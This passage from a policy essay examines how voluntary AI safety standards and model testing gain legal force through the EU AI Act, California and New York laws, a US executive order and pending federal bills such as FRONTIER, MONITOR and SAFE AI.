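Developers will still do most of the testing, because they can run a test every time they change a model. An outside assessor can check their work without repeating all of it. Suppose a developer submits 40 test results, four of them misreported. An assessor who repeats ten at random has about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four. The developer must not know in advance which ten the assessor will choose, and both have to agree beforehand how large a difference between the original and repeated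 scores counts as a discrepancy.

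## How standards and tests become legal duties

A standard or test result changes what a company must do only when a law, contract or court attaches a consequence to it. In the United States, for example, a developer may still be free to release a model even if an accredited laboratory reports that the model breaks into every practice network it tries.

### Five ways a voluntary standard gains force

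A standard becomes a legal duty most directly when a legislature names it in a statute. Montana did this in 2025 for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. This duty is light, because an operator can consider NIST's framework and still reject half of it for sensible reasons.

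A regulator can also presume that a product meets the law if its maker followed a particular standard. A maker can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to prove compliance itself. The European Union's AI Act uses this method.

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has followed a standard. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation that it finds through its own red-teaming, or through an internal review if it also substantially complies with NIST's risk profile for generative AI. President Biden ordered that profile in Executive Order 14110, and it now has legal effect in Texas even though the order is no longer in force.

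Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as the legislature first passed it, offered a similar defence. To use it, a company had to find and fix the violation and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Both states refer to the latest version of NIST's framework, so NIST can change what qualifies for protection without a vote in either legislature. The 2025 action plan recommends removing references to diversity and misinformation from the framework. If NIST removes them, a company could qualify for a defence to a discrimination claim by following a framework that contains less about discrimination.

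Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. In spring 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order creating a certification framework for companies that sell AI to the state. It covers only those vendors, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a standard adopted for one purpose can quickly set expectations for a whole market. A supplier that changes its product to win a state contract has little reason to keep a separate, worse version for other customers.

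Finally, a published standard can matter in a negligence case. The injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the standard is evidence of what careful companies do. Ropes & Gray warned clients after Executive Order 14409 that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A company that refused tests its competitors accepted might have to explain its refusal to a jury.

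Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though supplying radios was not yet general practice. Courts could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that skipped an obvious test because everyone else did.

Courts have barely begun to apply these ideas to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided what careful testing would have involved.

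### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and software that screens job applicants. The Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no figure. The EU expects engineers to find most of the missing detail in harmonised standards.

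The European Commission first asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their joint committee drafts it and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

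Authorities can still act against a system that is presumed to conform if it turns out to be dangerous. The presumption comes only from standards whose references are published in the Official Journal, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create one.

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the Act makes it harder to do without one. A company that makes certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside body that the government has approved, so even a company confident in its own methods may prefer to use the standards.

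This gives private committees much influence over what the law means in practice. The EU's highest court partly recognised the problem in 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to four toy safety standards. Its reasoning should also apply to AI standards, which would help small companies and charities that struggle to pay for ISO documents.

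### How far missing standards caused the delay

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and their first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did not get there until October 2025, nine months before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the duties. Under the proposal, they would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other suitable support existed, and no later than fixed final dates. The European Parliament and the member states removed the link to this confirmation and kept the final dates. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

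The compliance deadline for high-risk uses such as recruitment is now 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Commission's trigger is good evidence that missing standards were a cause of the delay. Without them, a small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and a wrong guess might have been very expensive. But the Act's duties never depended on harmonised standards. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies are late, but the Commission proposed a delay instead.

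Several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, which the Commission also gave as a reason for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies had asked for a two-year pause, partly because they thought the rules were too complicated and bad for competitiveness. Missing standards were probably the main reason for a delay of this length, but people who wanted a delay anyway could also use them as a respectable argument.

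Dropping the trigger was wise. Companies bound by the law also send experts to the committee that writes the standards, and under the Commission's plan they could have gained extra months before their duties applied whenever the committee failed to agree. With fixed dates, the duties will apply even if the committee is late again, so companies that want the certainty of a standard have a reason to finish it.

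### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU moved faster on models such as those behind chatbots, whose developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must report serious incidents.

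No harmonised standard existed for these duties, so the EU relied on a Code of Practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025 after less than ten months. Until harmonised standards exist, a developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, although doing so doesn't create a formal presumption of conformity.

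Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show by other means that it meets the same duties. This is the main difference from the White House commitments, which required nothing of companies that declined to sign.

The Code is also stricter about tests than CAISI's agreements. Under those agreements, developers "may" give CAISI a model with reduced safeguards, whereas signatories to the Code's safety chapter commit to giving evaluators suitable access, including to models with reduced safeguards where a test needs them. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators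 are scarce.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts who wrote the Code worked faster by giving up some of the protections of a consensus process. Participants could comment but not vote, and they had no right to appeal, which OMB's circular would require. This seems reasonable for a subject that changes every few months, if the Commission lets others revise the text regularly.

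### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

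New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the reference to the three kinds of source. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Neither state names particular standards for companies to adopt. The legal duty comes from what a company writes in its own framework. For example, a developer might write that it follows NIST's draft guideline on automated evaluations and will make at least 87 attempts in every hacking test. If it then makes only 30, it has broken its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though no law or standard required 87 attempts.

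A competitor that promised only "rigorous testing" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise, so the law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete numbers from the framework. A finished consensus standard would help, because a company that ignored it would leave a conspicuous gap in a public document. In late 2026, the standards that would matter most, on testing frontier models, are still drafts.

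California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a large company. The EU could fine a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue up to $150 million for one breach. But California's law already applies to companies that Congress has not regulated, and others are copying it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

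Some California legislators already want to go further and regulate what AI developers do, as well as what they disclose. On 7 December 2026 they introduced bills that would create safety standards, require plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### Executive Order 14365 and state laws

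President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI in ways he considers excessive. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and argues that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told officials to put pressure on states in other ways:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
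- The Commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Agencies must consider withholding other grants unless a state agrees not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.
- The president's advisers must draft a bill for Congress to do the same more generally.

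The advisers' bill must not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on states' own purchases of AI. Vendor certification, as in California, would therefore be safer from federal override than a law like SB 53.

The order has produced modest results. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law. The president had singled out that law in the order. The law also offered a defence to companies using NIST's framework, so the Justice Department was attacking a state law that rewarded companies for following another federal department's advice.

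In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a single national standard. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. It would also create a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals if Congress passed it as written.

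### Federal bills on testing before late 2026

Congress has discussed AI testbeds for years with little result. The TEST AI Act, which senators introduced in October 2023, would have expanded NIST's duty to build testbeds and required it to work with the Energy Department. The bill would have given agencies better places to test AI, but it would not have required companies to submit their models. A Senate committee approved it in 2024, but it never became law.

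In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The two bills could have used much the same laboratories, but the other would have let developers refuse testing.

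Congress moved faster in 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

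### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first published with Obernolte in July. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

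| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What standard applies | No binding federal safety standard | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, if a model is dangerous | Yes, every advanced model needs approval first | Yes, if the risk seems unacceptable |

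The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the most detail on how private verifiers might work. A verifier would apply for a licence with a plan listing its own benchmarks and methods. The regulator would grant the licence only if it found the plan adequate and the verifier independent of the AI industry, and would revoke it if technology made the methods obsolete. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, likes this approach because Congress would not write a single testing method into law. That is an advantage, given how quickly models have outgrown benchmarks. But two verifiers could use different tests, and each of the largest developers would choose and hire its own verifier, an arrangement that worked badly for credit ratings.

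The goal that verifiers would assess was also vague. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion. A company that forecast $2 billion in benefits could therefore call the risk acceptable, although other people would bear most of the loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers with a strong incentive to release a model would make this calculation themselves. A verifier would check the calculation for the largest companies, but neither the verifier nor the company would have an agreed way to count the benefits.

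Another flaw in the July text is that the regulator could raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, the law would not cover those models, and the regulator could not correct this.

The emergency powers were more carefully designed. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds by any other means. That clause would presumably have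 prevented a repeat of the export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, at least where officials based them on the risk of an imminent catastrophe.

MONITOR would go further by requiring approval for every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A statutory licence at least comes with published rules, which companies don't have under the administration's framework.

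The SAFE AI draft gives the government the most work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that another plan for compulsory assessment would bind only as far as CAISI could carry it out. It also suggested that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Both points apply to the SAFE AI draft. CAISI has about 30 staff, so placing six at each of five companies would leave nobody to build tests or study foreign models. Congress would have to fund a much larger agency, but probably not an enormous one.

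SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. To enforce a limit on capability growth, CAISI would need a measure that stays informative as models improve, but existing benchmarks often become less informative. Limits on inputs such as computing power might therefore be easier to enforce, though less closely related to the danger.

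When Beyer and his co-sponsors published an outline in November, he said they were still seeking advice on the text. Maloy praised the plan for bringing in "an outside set of eyes", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

Starting dates may matter as much as any of these powers. If Congress passed FRONTIER on 1 March 2027, the regulator would have until 28 August to write the main rules under the bill's July timetable, and large developers would have to publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. If Congress passed SAFE on the same day, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other duties would begin around September 2028. MONITOR's approval system also could not start until somebody had written the tests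 and licensed the organisations to run them.

Eighteen months is a long time in this field, so Congress could require the simplest duties immediately, such as reporting incidents and giving CAISI access to new models. Those need far less preparation than a full set of safety standards.

Congress would have to act unusually fast to pass any of these bills in 2026. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

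### Do voluntary standards prepare for regulation or replace it?

People who want to start with voluntary standards argue that legislators can't write sensible duties until engineers know what to measure. Their best example is published safety frameworks. A few companies wrote the first ones voluntarily, sixteen promised in Seoul to do the same, and California then made it a legal duty for large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of consensus on such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws. The July text of FRONTIER called for frameworks that incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", which is close to California's wording.

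Europe's delay also supports this argument, because the EU set duties before it had standards to explain them and then had to postpone those duties by at least a year. If CEN and CENELEC had started earlier, companies would have had a much weaker case for waiting.

The September 2026 safety pact may be changing from a promise into a duty in the same way. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A deadline makes it easier to see which companies have kept their promise. But the auditors still have no generally accepted criteria, so a company could meet the deadline with a very lenient audit.

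Critics reply that voluntary measures let politicians and companies claim that a problem is under control. The Great American AI Act is the clearest case, because it would have banned state laws that companies had to obey while making its own testing programme voluntary. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law. The July version of FRONTIER would also have indefinitely blocked new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which removes much of that danger.

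Companies have also tried to shape the law that would replace their promises. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considered the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were. A company that helps write voluntary standards has useful knowledge to offer Congress, but also a reason to propose the rules that burden it least.

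It is harder to show that voluntary standards have delayed a federal law. More than three years after Biden ordered guidelines on evaluation, no federal statute generally requires a developer to let anyone test a frontier model. But Congress has also failed to pass many technology bills on subjects where no voluntary standard could serve as an excuse, and California and New York passed laws while NIST was still drafting.

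Voluntary standards have been most useful as preparation for regulation when nobody could avoid a legal duty by delaying the standards. For example, developers knew their duties under EU law would begin in August 2025 whether or not they liked the text of the EU's Code of Practice. Standards are more likely to replace regulation when legal duties cannot begin until a committee finishes the standards, or when companies receive protection from other laws before they have accepted any firm duty.

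Congress could avoid both problems by setting a start date and naming NIST's current guidance as the default until a suitable consensus standard exists. NIST would first have to rewrite some of that guidance as requirements, because much of it is advice that no inspector could enforce. Companies that disliked the result would then have a strong reason to help SC 42 finish a better standard.
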